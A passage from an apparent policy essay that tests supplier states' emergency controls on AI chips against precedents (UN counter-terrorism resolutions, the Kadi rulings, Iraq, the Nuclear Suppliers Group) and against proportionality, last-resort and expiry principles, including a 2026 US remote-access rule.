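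In *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009), the political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar defends emergency power on different grounds. She rejects Schmitt's picture of an emergency as a gap in the normal order. Liberal governments always have to weigh rights against safety, and in her view an emergency changes the balance, but both still count. A quarantine can therefore be consistent with liberal principles, as long as officials still have to justify it and answer for it.

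This is a better account of emergencies than Schmitt's, and it supports a supplier state that wants to stop one dangerous training run. But the state can't use it to argue that its ordinary duties no longer apply, which may be the excuse it most wants. If Malaysia had a claim to be consulted before the emergency, it still has one during it. The supplier state may have to set that claim aside for a week, but it then owes Malaysia an explanation and a reason to believe that the suspension will end.

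## Emergency claims made by some states over others

People affected by another state's emergency measure cannot vote out the government responsible, and they seldom have a court to turn to. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both governments have accepted its jurisdiction. Canada withdrew disputes over its fishing measures from the Court's jurisdiction ten months before it seized the Spanish trawler *Estai*, so the Court never ruled on whether the seizure was legal.

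The American order against Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks, too short to show how such a power develops. States have claimed emergency powers over one another for much longer to deal with terrorism and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

### Fifteen governments make law for everyone

On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373. It required every UN member to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze suspects' assets and tighten border controls. The Council's earlier binding orders had concerned particular conflicts, but this one applied everywhere, had no end date and is still in force.

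In *International authority and the emergency problematique*, the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) points out that the Council took some of these duties from a 1999 treaty that most governments had not ratified. Governments that had rejected the treaty or not yet ratified it now had to obey part of it because the Council's fifteen members had voted, without public debate, to impose those duties. The deputy ambassador of Colombia, one of the fifteen, later asked, "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?"

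The permanent members have always said that the UN Charter, which every government accepted when it joined, gave them this power. But a government that agreed to obey the Security Council in a crisis did not obviously agree to let it write permanent criminal law.

American officials modelled most of the resolution on their own counter-terrorism laws, so the United States had to change almost nothing. According to Kreuder-Sonnen, the consequences were worst in smaller developing countries, whose governments used the new rules against their domestic opponents. A worldwide licensing system for compute could do similar damage, because it would require every government to find out who runs large data centres and what they do there, and some governments would welcome an excuse to collect that information.

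In April 2004 the Council again made law for all states, ordering them in Resolution 1540 to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from private groups. Pakistan had recently admitted that Abdul Qadeer Khan, the father of its nuclear weapons programme, was involved in a network that sold nuclear parts to North Korea and Libya. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) notes that the resolution was quicker than negotiating a treaty and did not authorise force.

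This time governments objected. *India, Pak join forces against US move on N-proliferation* (Varadarajan, 2004) reported that India and Pakistan denied that the UN Security Council could compel a country to pass laws. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, said that the threat was not imminent and that a body in which five nuclear powers hold a veto was the wrong one to oversee it, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. One speaker in the Council's debate said that "those who are bound should be heard".

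The sponsors did listen to them to some extent, taking the draft to regional groups and changing some of the wording. All fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including Pakistan, then voted for it, as the record of *Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* shows. Pakistan's vote was sincere, since Akram told the Council that his government shared the aim. Still, the vote is evidence of consent from only those fifteen governments, not the other 176. When the Council passed a similar resolution about foreign fighters in 2014, hardly anyone outside universities complained.

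### Frozen without a hearing

Resolution 1267 of the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on the Taliban in 1999. The Council later extended them to al-Qaeda and then to anyone it associated with either group, anywhere in the world. A committee of the Council's fifteen members puts names on a list, and every state must freeze the listed people's money and stop them travelling. In the early years, the committee gave listed people no hearing, and no independent body reviewed its decisions.

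In October 2001 the committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the European Union froze his funds. Kadi sued, and in 2005 a lower EU court ruled that it had almost no power to review a measure that carried out a Council decision. The higher court overturned that ruling in 2008.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Communities' *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation* (2008), the judges did not require a hearing before the freeze, because advance notice would let the target move the money. But officials should have told Kadi the grounds as soon as possible afterwards, and in almost seven years they had not shown him any evidence. The court annulled the freeze as it applied to him, but because the accusation might have been true, it left the freeze in effect for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

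The European Commission then sent Kadi a summary of the accusations, read his reply and kept him on its list. He sued again, and won again in 2013. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court’s ‘Kadi II’ judgment* (2013) explains that the authority has to show that its reasons are well founded, and the accused person does not have to disprove them. Officials may sometimes keep evidence from the accused for security reasons, but they can't cite secrecy as a reason to keep it from the judges. Nobody had produced any evidence that Kadi was involved in terrorism. The UN had taken him off its own list in 2012, after eleven years.

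Governments usually cite secrecy as the reason outsiders cannot check an emergency decision. The Kadi rulings suggest a solution, since a judge can read secret evidence without publishing it.

The first Kadi ruling also changed the UN. In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson to consider requests for removal from the list (United Nations, 2009). Lang's *Alternatives to Adjudication in International Law* describes the office as formally weak because it can't make binding decisions and lacks institutional independence. Yet up to 2023, when the study appeared, the Council had never overridden a recommendation to remove someone. One reason is that since 2011 such a recommendation has taken effect after 60 days unless every member of the committee agrees to reject it or one of them refers the case to the full Council.

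By September 2024 the committee had decided 102 cases through this process and granted 71 of the requests, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024). People with strong cases are more likely to apply, and the Ombudsperson asks whether there is good reason to keep someone on the list now, not whether there was at the start. A man who left al-Qaeda ten years ago might win, for example. The figures therefore don't show that 70 percent of the names on the list were mistakes. But 66 people and 28 organisations came off the list this way, and many of them might still be on it if nobody outside the committee had reviewed their cases.

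The reform has limits. According to the legal blog Opinio Juris, the European judges held in 2013 that the UN's procedure did not guarantee effective judicial protection, even with an Ombudsperson. In a 2024 report, the Ombudsperson still complained that the office lacked full autonomy. The office's mandate runs out in June 2027 unless the Council renews it, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*, but the sanctions have no end date.

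### Why one power stayed and the other shrank

The United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both the lawmaking and the blacklist as they were. They succeeded with the lawmaking but had to make concessions on the blacklist. Kreuder-Sonnen tries to explain the difference in his book *Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, which he summarises in *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, published by E-International Relations.

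He argues that the outcome depends on which side makes the more convincing case about proportionality. Emergency powers tend to become normal if people still feel the danger, the powers seem to work, and they don't violate rights that nearly everyone recognises. In 2004 the fear of terrorists with nuclear weapons was strong, and the lawmaking interfered only with the sovereignty of states, which few people outside the objecting governments minded. But the blacklist denied individuals a chance to answer an accusation, and the fear had faded by the time the dispute over it peaked, between 2006 and 2012.

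The World Health Organization fits the same pattern. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, its officials issued travel warnings without authority and against China's wishes. The disease was soon contained, and in 2005 member states wrote many of the new powers into law, including the power to declare a health emergency. The WHO's authority shrank after a backlash against its handling of the swine flu pandemic.

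This account is persuasive, but besides good arguments, Kadi had a court that could stop a freeze from operating in 27 countries whose banks the Council needed. India and Pakistan also had a good argument in 2004, but no court to take it to. In his article on the same subject, Kreuder-Sonnen himself gives more weight to power, noting that any permanent member can veto the repeal of a measure the Council has already ordered.

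Neither explanation is encouraging for states affected by compute controls. Much of their complaint is about sovereignty, and complaints of that kind moved few outsiders in 2004. Fear of AI is also unlikely to fade while AI keeps improving. These states would do better to show how the controls harm particular people, such as patients whose hospital loses its machines. Judges in the other supplier states might also help them. If a ban depends on Dutch export licences, a Dutch or European court can ask for the reasons behind it. The MATCH Act would weaken that check by applying American rules to ASML directly.

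### Iraq's missing weapons

In March 2003 the United States, Britain and a few allies invaded Iraq after failing to get the Security Council's support. President George W. Bush had said the previous October that America could not wait for final proof, which might come "in the form of a mushroom cloud". A British government dossier claimed that Iraq could use some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Council that Iraq had mobile factories for making biological weapons. That claim came largely from one Iraqi defector, who later admitted he had made it up.

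Britain's lawyers argued that Security Council resolutions going back to 1990 already authorised force against Iraq. They did not plead necessity. In Britain's public case, however, the danger from Iraq's supposed weapons made the war seem urgent.

UN inspectors had been back in Iraq since November 2002. On 7 March their head, Hans Blix, told the Council that the remaining disarmament work would take months. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported the same day that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

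The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, then searched the country for the weapons. It found only some old chemical shells. In its final report, in 2004, the group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had given up its biological weapons programme by about 1996. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. That ambition was a future danger, which sanctions and inspections were containing, though a defender of the war could cite it as proof that the danger was real.

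A British inquiry led by Sir John Chilcot reported in 2016 that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat in March 2003. It found that the government had presented its judgments about Iraq's weapons "with a certainty that was not justified", and that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options.

Iraq's case should worry anyone who expects independent testing to prevent false alarms about AI. Independent inspectors were in the country with fairly good access, but the governments that wanted to act overrode them. Several governments that opposed the war also wrongly suspected that Iraq was hiding weapons, but they wanted to let the inspectors finish, which would have done much to correct the mistake.

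### One owner for the atom

In June 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, about nine of them. Bernard Baruch, President Truman's representative, proposed to a UN commission that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium mines, and license and inspect the rest. No country could use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

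The Soviet Union replied five days later that governments should first ban and destroy the bombs, then discuss controls, which reversed Baruch's order. Moscow had clear reasons to dislike his version. Soviet scientists would have had to stop work on a bomb and let inspectors in while the Americans still had bombs and would always know how to make them. The Soviet Union would also have lost its veto in a body where the United States could usually count on a majority. In July, with the talks under way, the Americans tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll.

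At the end of the year the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing, because the plan was mainly meant to restrain the Soviet Union and couldn't work without it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Stalin badly wanted a bomb, and perhaps no plan would have stopped him. But this one gave him little reason to stop, because it left the United States ahead until the last step.

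Scher and colleagues avoid part of this problem by giving China a seat on their Executive Council from the start. Amodei's coalition doesn't, and it would ask China to accept a disadvantage with no fixed end. Under either plan, states would still dispute who has to stop first.

### The exporters' club

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use both the reactor and the heavy water peacefully, and its government called the test a peaceful explosion. India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons, so it had not broken that treaty.

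The nuclear exporters decided to tighten their own rules. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting privately in London. They invited no country that was only a buyer. By 1977 the group had fifteen members and had agreed on guidelines, which it published in early 1978. Members would sell certain nuclear items only to governments that promised not to use them to make explosives, accepted international inspection of the items and guarded them properly. They also agreed to be cautious about selling the means to enrich uranium or extract plutonium.

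The group then held no general meeting for more than a decade. It became active again in 1991, when inspectors found after the Gulf War that Iraq had used ordinary industrial imports in a secret weapons programme. The next year the members added rules for such equipment and agreed to make major nuclear sales only to the five recognised nuclear powers and to countries that opened all their nuclear sites to inspection. By 2013 the Nuclear Suppliers Group had 48 members, which meet every year and decide by consensus. Nobody declared an emergency in 1974, but the group began as a hurried response to one explosion and still exists more than fifty years later.

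The group's defenders say it stopped exporters from undercutting each other on safety and made full inspection a standard condition of buying a reactor. They can also point out that only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, while President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 or more by the 1970s. The group deserves some of the credit, though the treaty and American security guarantees probably deserve more. It did not stop Pakistan from building nuclear weapons. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and his agents bought many of the parts from European companies.

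Buyers complained that the group was a cartel, and that the treaty had promised them help with peaceful nuclear energy in return for giving up the bomb. The group's treatment of India strengthened that complaint. In 2008 the United States, which wanted closer relations with India, persuaded the other members to exempt India from the rule on full inspection, even though India still had not signed the treaty and the group had been formed in response to India's test. Pakistan wanted similar treatment and didn't get it.

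### How well the comparison fits compute

In all these cases, the states that judged the danger would suffer little if they were wrong. Kadi lost the use of his money, most of those killed in the war were Iraqis, and buyers of reactors had to follow rules that the nuclear powers did not apply to themselves. This can distort even honest officials' judgment, because people are less careful about harm that falls on someone else.

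These cases may be unrepresentative, though, because most are famous for going wrong or lasting a long time. When Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, it claimed no continuing power over anyone's ships. Iraq is also a poor guide to how much harm compute controls would do, because refusing to sell chips is very different from an invasion. Outsiders can also check a claim about an AI model more easily than a claim about a hidden weapons factory, if they are given access to the model.

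Other differences weaken the supplier states' case. The Security Council acted under a treaty, and they have none. By the 1990s nearly every country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the nuclear exporters could say that they were mostly holding buyers to a promise. No government has made a comparable promise about AI. Nuclear exporters also restrict a small range of goods, whereas hospitals, banks and universities all use advanced chips. Supplier states cannot expect their controls to last fifty years, because the computing needed to train a given AI system keeps falling, while a bomb still needs about as much plutonium as it did in 1974.

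The Nuclear Suppliers Group is still the most useful precedent for states that supply AI chips, because its members will normally sell a reactor to a country that opens its nuclear sites to inspectors. The chip suppliers could offer similar terms, and they could correct the worst unfairness of the nuclear rules by opening their own data centres to the same inspectors.

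## Proportionality and last resort

Selling chips to any country that accepts inspectors would restrict buyers much less than refusing to sell. If inspectors also caught most of the dangerous projects, a refusal would be hard to defend under the principle lawyers call proportionality.

In the 1950s Bavaria refused to let a pharmacist open a pharmacy in the town of Traunreut. Officials thought the area had enough already and that more competition would tempt pharmacists to handle medicines carelessly. In 1958 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court sided with the pharmacist. Bavaria had a good aim, but it could protect the public by checking pharmacists' qualifications and inspecting their shops. The judges added that a state may turn away a qualified applicant for reasons unrelated to the applicant only to prevent a serious danger that is proven or highly probable.

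Courts usually test proportionality in three steps. A measure must be suitable, meaning that it helps achieve its aim. It must be the least restrictive measure that would achieve the aim about as well. It must also be balanced, meaning that the harm it prevents outweighs the harm it does. A measure that fails any step is disproportionate.

The second step of proportionality compares restrictions with each other, while the last-resort test is whether the government needed to impose any restriction at all. Suppose the mildest rule that would work would require Malaysian data centres to report their largest customers to Washington. That rule would still fail the last-resort test if Malaysia would have collected the names itself if asked. A sensible version of the test requires only that no alternative still has a reasonable chance of working in time. No restriction could pass a literal version,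 because a government can always make one more request.

### Emergencies in human rights law

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a government suspend some rights during an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". Lawyers call this derogation. The government must proclaim the emergency officially, tell the other parties to the treaty which rights it has suspended and why, and go no further than the situation strictly requires. It may never suspend the bans on torture and slavery. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights sets much the same conditions.

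In 1984 a group of legal experts met in Siracusa, Sicily, to set out what the Covenant requires. The resulting Siracusa Principles aren't binding, but lawyers often rely on them. Under the principles, a government has to justify each emergency measure separately, and it can't use one if its ordinary powers would be adequate. It may not act "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". A forecast that AI might cause a catastrophe within ten years would not meet that standard.

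A British case shows how courts apply these rules. After the attacks of September 2001, Britain derogated from the European Convention so that it could imprison foreign terrorism suspects without trial if it could not deport them. In 2004 some of the prisoners challenged this before nine judges of the House of Lords. All but one of the judges accepted that there was an emergency, yet eight of the nine ruled against the government. British suspects posed a similar danger and remained free, so it was hard to argue that the foreigners had to be in prison. The European Court of Human Rights agreed in 2009.

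These treaties protect individuals from a government that has power over them, usually their own, so a state such as Malaysia has no human rights to invoke against the United States. A Malaysian engineer who loses her job because of an American rule could not normally bring a claim under the Covenant either, and the Covenant in any case contains no right to property or to buy chips.

The method still applies to relations between states. A supplier state that has established an emergency still has to justify each measure. If its own companies pose the same danger, it should explain why a restriction falls on foreigners. The requirement of a threat to the life of the nation applies less well. It protects freedom from arbitrary imprisonment, which matters more than a chip order, so a state can refuse a sale over a smaller danger.

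Trade law already applies a similar test between governments. Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres because mosquitoes that carry dengue breed in the rainwater that old tyres collect. The European Communities challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization, whose Appellate Body accepted in 2007 that it was necessary to protect health. Brazil still lost, because it let in retreads from its partners in a South American trade bloc, an exemption unrelated to health. This reasoning is sound even though a government that restricts chips would probably avoid the test by relying on the trade treaty's security exception, which leaves it much more discretion.

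### Six ways to control compute

The main measures, from the least restrictive to the most, are these:

| Measure | Danger it addresses | Legitimate uses it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting large purchases | Clusters that nobody knows about | None directly, though buyers reveal their plans |
| Location checks on chips | Smuggling | Few, unless a check fails or an owner moves chips for a good reason |
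| Licences for large clusters | Careless or hostile developers training powerful systems | Large scientific and commercial projects, while they wait or if officials refuse |
| Limits on remote use | Barred companies renting chips abroad | Those companies' harmless work, and the data centres' income from it |
| Denial of chips | Anything dangerous the buyer might do with them | Nearly everything the buyer wanted them for, including medicine and research |
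| Forced shutdown | A particular system that is about to do harm | Everything else on the same machines |

A server can check a chip's location by timing its reply, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip in Hong Kong, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, needs at least 17 milliseconds to receive a question from a server in Singapore and return an answer. If the answer arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. Because the check only measures distance, it can expose a smuggled chip without revealing what anyone is computing, but it can't stop a barred company from renting a chip in a permitted location.

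Licences vary more than the other measures. A licence could be open to any developer that meets published safety and security standards, which resembles Bavaria's checks on pharmacists' qualifications, or it could depend on where the parent company has its headquarters, which is more like refusing a qualified pharmacist a licence because the town already has enough pharmacies.

The order also depends on how long a measure lasts and how many people it affects. Shutting down one cluster for two days restricts a country much less than denying it new chips for ten years. None of the six measures does much about a dangerous system that someone has already trained and copied, since running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original.

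### The American rule of November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November and combines several of these measures. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The stated aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing chip restrictions.

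Under one part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Such rentals were previously legal. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its rules did not cover cloud computing. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence.

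The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whoever the customer is. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required reports are made. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. BIS warns that it may punish countries that "tolerate evasion", for example by restricting their exports to the United States. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced.

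BIS warns that foreign actors could use AI to develop better weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, or for cyberattacks, theft of algorithms and disinformation. These are things hostile governments might do with AI, and BIS does not list AI escaping human control. An executive order makes "Super Intelligence" the official replacement for "artificial intelligence", so the phrase is not a forecast of catastrophe. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule partly because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The rule is therefore a security measure, but a defender of the emergency argument might still hope to justify it.

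BIS gives the same reason for choosing all five countries, a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, meaning that chips end up with someone who shouldn't have them. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the rule gives no evidence for individual countries. It notes that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, is suspected of breaking the export rules, but that BIS does not give this as the reason. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) also finds no explanation for including Brazil, and suggests that the real reason is a project under construction at the port of Pecém. If so, controlling that project would have restricted Brazil much less than requiring licences for the whole country.

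### How the governments responded

Singapore was careful not to quarrel. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson as saying the country does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws. Two ministries said on 17 November that they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

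Thailand's head of investment promotion expected the US chip export controls to have no effect on the country, because most of its big digital investors are American (bangkokbiznews, *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ*, 2026). The central bank held a similar view (Thailand Business News, *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs*, 2026). But the exemption that reassures the Thai government could also give American cloud companies an advantage over other data centre operators in Thailand (The Nation Thailand, *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19*, 2026).

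Malaysia has more to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, first said that data centres should comply with the US rule on AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he also asked Washington to clarify what the rule meant for licences and for services to third parties. By 1 December he was telling parliament that his officials were struggling to enforce the rule because they did not know who was importing the chips. He had asked the United States for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

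The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament the same day that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not stop Chinese or other investors from making chips there for their own markets. He said he did not expect a problem because Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted its chip industry to advance (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). A government's agreement should not count for much as consent if it had no other choice.

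Five days later Anwar sent two ministers to ask chipmakers about the effects, saying tens of thousands of workers could be affected. He had raised the matter with Singapore, hoped to raise it with Indonesia's president, and wanted Southeast Asian countries to take a common position, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026).

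### Does the rule pass?

The limits on remote use suit their stated aim. If Chinese companies can't own the best American chips, letting them rent thousands in Johor defeats the purpose of the ban. The licences for five countries are less obviously suitable, because smugglers won't apply honestly. They help only if officials have time to investigate who is really buying.

As a defence against an AI catastrophe, the rule is much weaker. Its limits on remote use apply above 12 million units of total processing performance, a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Each can do about 10^15 operations a second at most, and developers typically get perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. Together the chips would then do

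760 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations a second

At that speed, 10^24 operations take about 3.3 million seconds, or 38 days. Scher and colleagues would ban any training above that number. A Chinese company could reach their limit in that time without its data centre needing a licence under this part of the rule. As Morrison Foerster explain, the threshold applies to a single data centre or a linked group, so the company could also rent more computing power from an unconnected data centre. The rule does not slow American companies, which can train systems far above that limit.

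BIS may still have chosen the right threshold, since a lower one would catch more harmless customers and officials may only want to slow large Chinese projects. But the fear of extinction can't justify a rule that leaves most of the danger in place.

The rule has more trouble with the second step of proportionality, mainly because of its exemption. If reports are enough to make an American company's data centre in Malaysia safe, a Japanese or Malaysian company could offer the same reports. American officials can reply that companies based at home are easier for them to investigate and punish. This is a fair reason to ask more of foreign companies, such as inspections or a deposit that they lose if chips go missing, but not to deny them the exemption whatever they offer. Britain, similarly, could not imprison foreign suspects while managing similar British ones without prison.

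Malaysia's possible losses are large, but the public can't judge whether the country licences are proportionate unless BIS shows how many chips each country has let through and how many fewer it expects to get through under the rule. The remote-use limits are easier to defend because they apply to particular customers and officials review applications case by case. Their exemption for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos, protects at least one kind of harmless work.

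The rule looks hardest to defend as a last resort. It took effect two months before the deadline for public comments, 19 January 2027. Earlier notice would probably have set off a rush for chips, but officials could have approached the five governments privately. As the Malaysian minister's request suggests, they could have started by giving Malaysia the importers' names and seeing whether it stopped the leaks. If Washington had tried this and Malaysia had done nothing, the country licence would be much easier to defend. BIS also knew from its own advice that the rules did not cover renting, although large AI rentals became a serious concern only recently.

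### When the feared loss is extinction

A defender of the emergency argument may say that the balancing step is pointless because no restriction could fail it. With about eight billion people alive, a measure that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, not counting future generations. Tens of thousands of Malaysian jobs may look like a small loss by comparison, and if the measure cuts the chance by one in a thousand, almost any loss looks small.

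The trouble is that the defender is weighing all the controls together. Each added restriction should have to justify itself by the risk that it removes beyond what the milder ones already remove. Suppose that a group of supplier states adds controls one at a time, with these invented results:

| Controls in force | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 2.00% |
| Reporting and location checks | 1.80% |
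| The above, plus licences for large clusters | 1.50% |
| The above, plus limits on remote use | 1.45% |
| The above, plus denial of chips | 1.48% |

The whole package cuts the danger by about a quarter, but comparing only the first and last rows hides the fact that denying chips raised the risk by 0.03 percentage points, or 2.4 million more deaths on average. This is perhaps because the countries that lost access built their own chips and trained their systems where no inspector could go. The enormous size of the loss makes it more important to find out whether each restriction lowers or raises the risk, and does not justify approving all of them.

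The requirement to choose the least restrictive effective measure also applies however large the possible loss is. If reporting and inspection would remove as much risk as denying chips, denial is unjustified, even if the risk is that everyone dies.

This reply doesn't defeat the objection completely. If denying chips lowered the risk from 1.45 to 1.44 percent, it would save 800,000 lives on average, and weighing expected lives saved would justify a great deal of harm. But nobody can measure a change that small. With a realistic margin of error, the supplier states would not know whether they had made the world slightly safer or slightly more dangerous, and they would have imposed a definite loss on other people for a benefit that might not exist.

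Human rights law also gives a reason not to judge emergency measures only by the size of the danger. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, governments may suspend some rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but they may not torture anyone even then. Denying chips to a data centre in Johor is nothing like torture, so the ban doesn't rule it out. But the ban does suggest that people can take a terrible danger seriously without accepting every measure that might reduce it.

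The objection also applies to costs at home. If any cost is small compared with extinction, so is the cost of pausing American AI companies or of sharing decisions with Malaysia. A government that treats only foreigners' losses as negligible is not really basing its decisions on the risk of extinction.

### Compensation and safe uses

Payment can sometimes make a disproportionate measure proportionate. The German state of Hesse once required publishers to give a library a free copy of everything they printed. In 1981 the Federal Constitutional Court accepted this for ordinary books, but not for expensive works printed in small numbers, where giving up a copy without payment was too great a burden.

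But payment helps only with balance. Paying the publisher would not have justified the rule if the library had no use for the books, or if borrowing them for a day would have been enough. Similarly, a supplier state can't justify a harsh measure by paying for it when a mild one would work. Article 27 of the International Law Commission's articles leaves open the possibility of compensation after a successful plea of necessity, and a supplier state could reasonably pay for cancelled orders and idle buildings. Compensating a country for an industry that never develops, or for its dependence on someone else's AI, would be much harder.

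Guaranteed access to chips for safe uses would often be better than money, because it prevents part of the loss. The exemption for recommender systems, which lets a Chinese online shop keep renting American chips to recommend products, shows that American officials are willing to try this. Guaranteeing chips for reading X-rays or forecasting monsoons, in any country, would make at least as much sense. But a cluster used for weather forecasts by day could be used to train something else at night, so the operator would have to check what customers are running. Hospitals might reasonably accept these checks in return for a reliable supply.

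The promise must also hold during a dispute. In June 2026 the American government cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models within hours, and a promise that the government could withdraw as quickly would be of little use to a hospital.

Nuclear fuel offers a better model. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to fuel a typical large reactor. A country whose normal supply fails for political reasons can buy from the reserve if it accepts full inspection and the agency has no unresolved concerns about it. An international body could similarly run a few monitored data centres outside the supplier states and sell time on them for approved uses. It would need its own stock of spare chips because data centre hardware wears out in a few years, whereas uranium keeps for decades.

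## Expiry, renewal and accountability afterwards

A restriction on chips that is proportionate at first can become disproportionate by lasting too long. Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance each year that a government will gravely misuse its control over compute. The chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5 percent, over twenty years and about 22 percent over fifty.

A long emergency isn't necessarily a mistake, because the danger that controls prevent also builds up over the years. But as algorithms improve, compute controls remove less of the danger, while the opportunity to misuse them remains. The earlier comparison used invented units in which a lasting tyranny counts as a loss of 60. In those units, suppose controls prevent an expected loss of 1.2 in their first year and half as much in each year after that. Over three years they would prevent a loss of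 2.1 and add about 0.9 through misuse, which makes them well worth having. Over ten years they would prevent 2.4 and add 2.9, which makes them worse than having no controls.

### An emergency with no end date

A rule that ends the emergency "when the danger has passed" might never end it. Wars usually end and floods recede, but people will still know how to train powerful AI systems. A year without a catastrophe doesn't settle much either, because it fits both officials' claim that the controls worked and critics' claim that the danger was never real.

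Scher and colleagues want to halt AI development until it can continue without catastrophic danger. They suggest several conditions for lifting the halt, including that researchers have built up a record over years of solving problems in AI alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they prefer a design that permits a much longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is. That preference is sensible given the uncertainty, but they also suggest that leaders may want to solve unemployment and other problems before lifting the halt. If leaders imposed the halt for fear of extinction and then prolonged it for fear of unemployment, its purpose would have changed, as that of Germany's emergency decrees did before 1933.

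The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues attach to their proposal has no end date. Its members would hold a review conference every three years. Any member could recommend an amendment, but adopting one would require consensus in the Executive Council. Because the Council would start with only the United States and China as members, either could keep the halt in place by withholding its consent. Scher and colleagues see this as protection against short-term pressure to loosen the rules. Under an expiry clause, by contrast, a power ends on a set date unless enough people vote to keep it.

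The draft has one real expiry clause. The head of the agreement's technical body could change the training limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

Under the draft, a member could withdraw by giving twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over its larger chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb them. Countries that never joined would be in much the same position, since members would deny them AI chips and could use force against them on the same grounds. Only members would be invited to the review conferences.

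Scher and colleagues say these withdrawal terms go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. They have good reason for the terms, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested nuclear weapons. But under these terms, a government that signed would bind all its successors, however the evidence changed.

### Renewals that get harder

In "The Emergency Constitution", Ackerman (2004) proposed an emergency power that becomes harder to extend over time. The executive could act alone for a week, or two weeks at most if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority of legislators could then extend the emergency for about two months. The next two-month extension would need 60 percent of the votes, the one after that 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent. In The American Prospect, he wrote that he had "no stake in these particular details".

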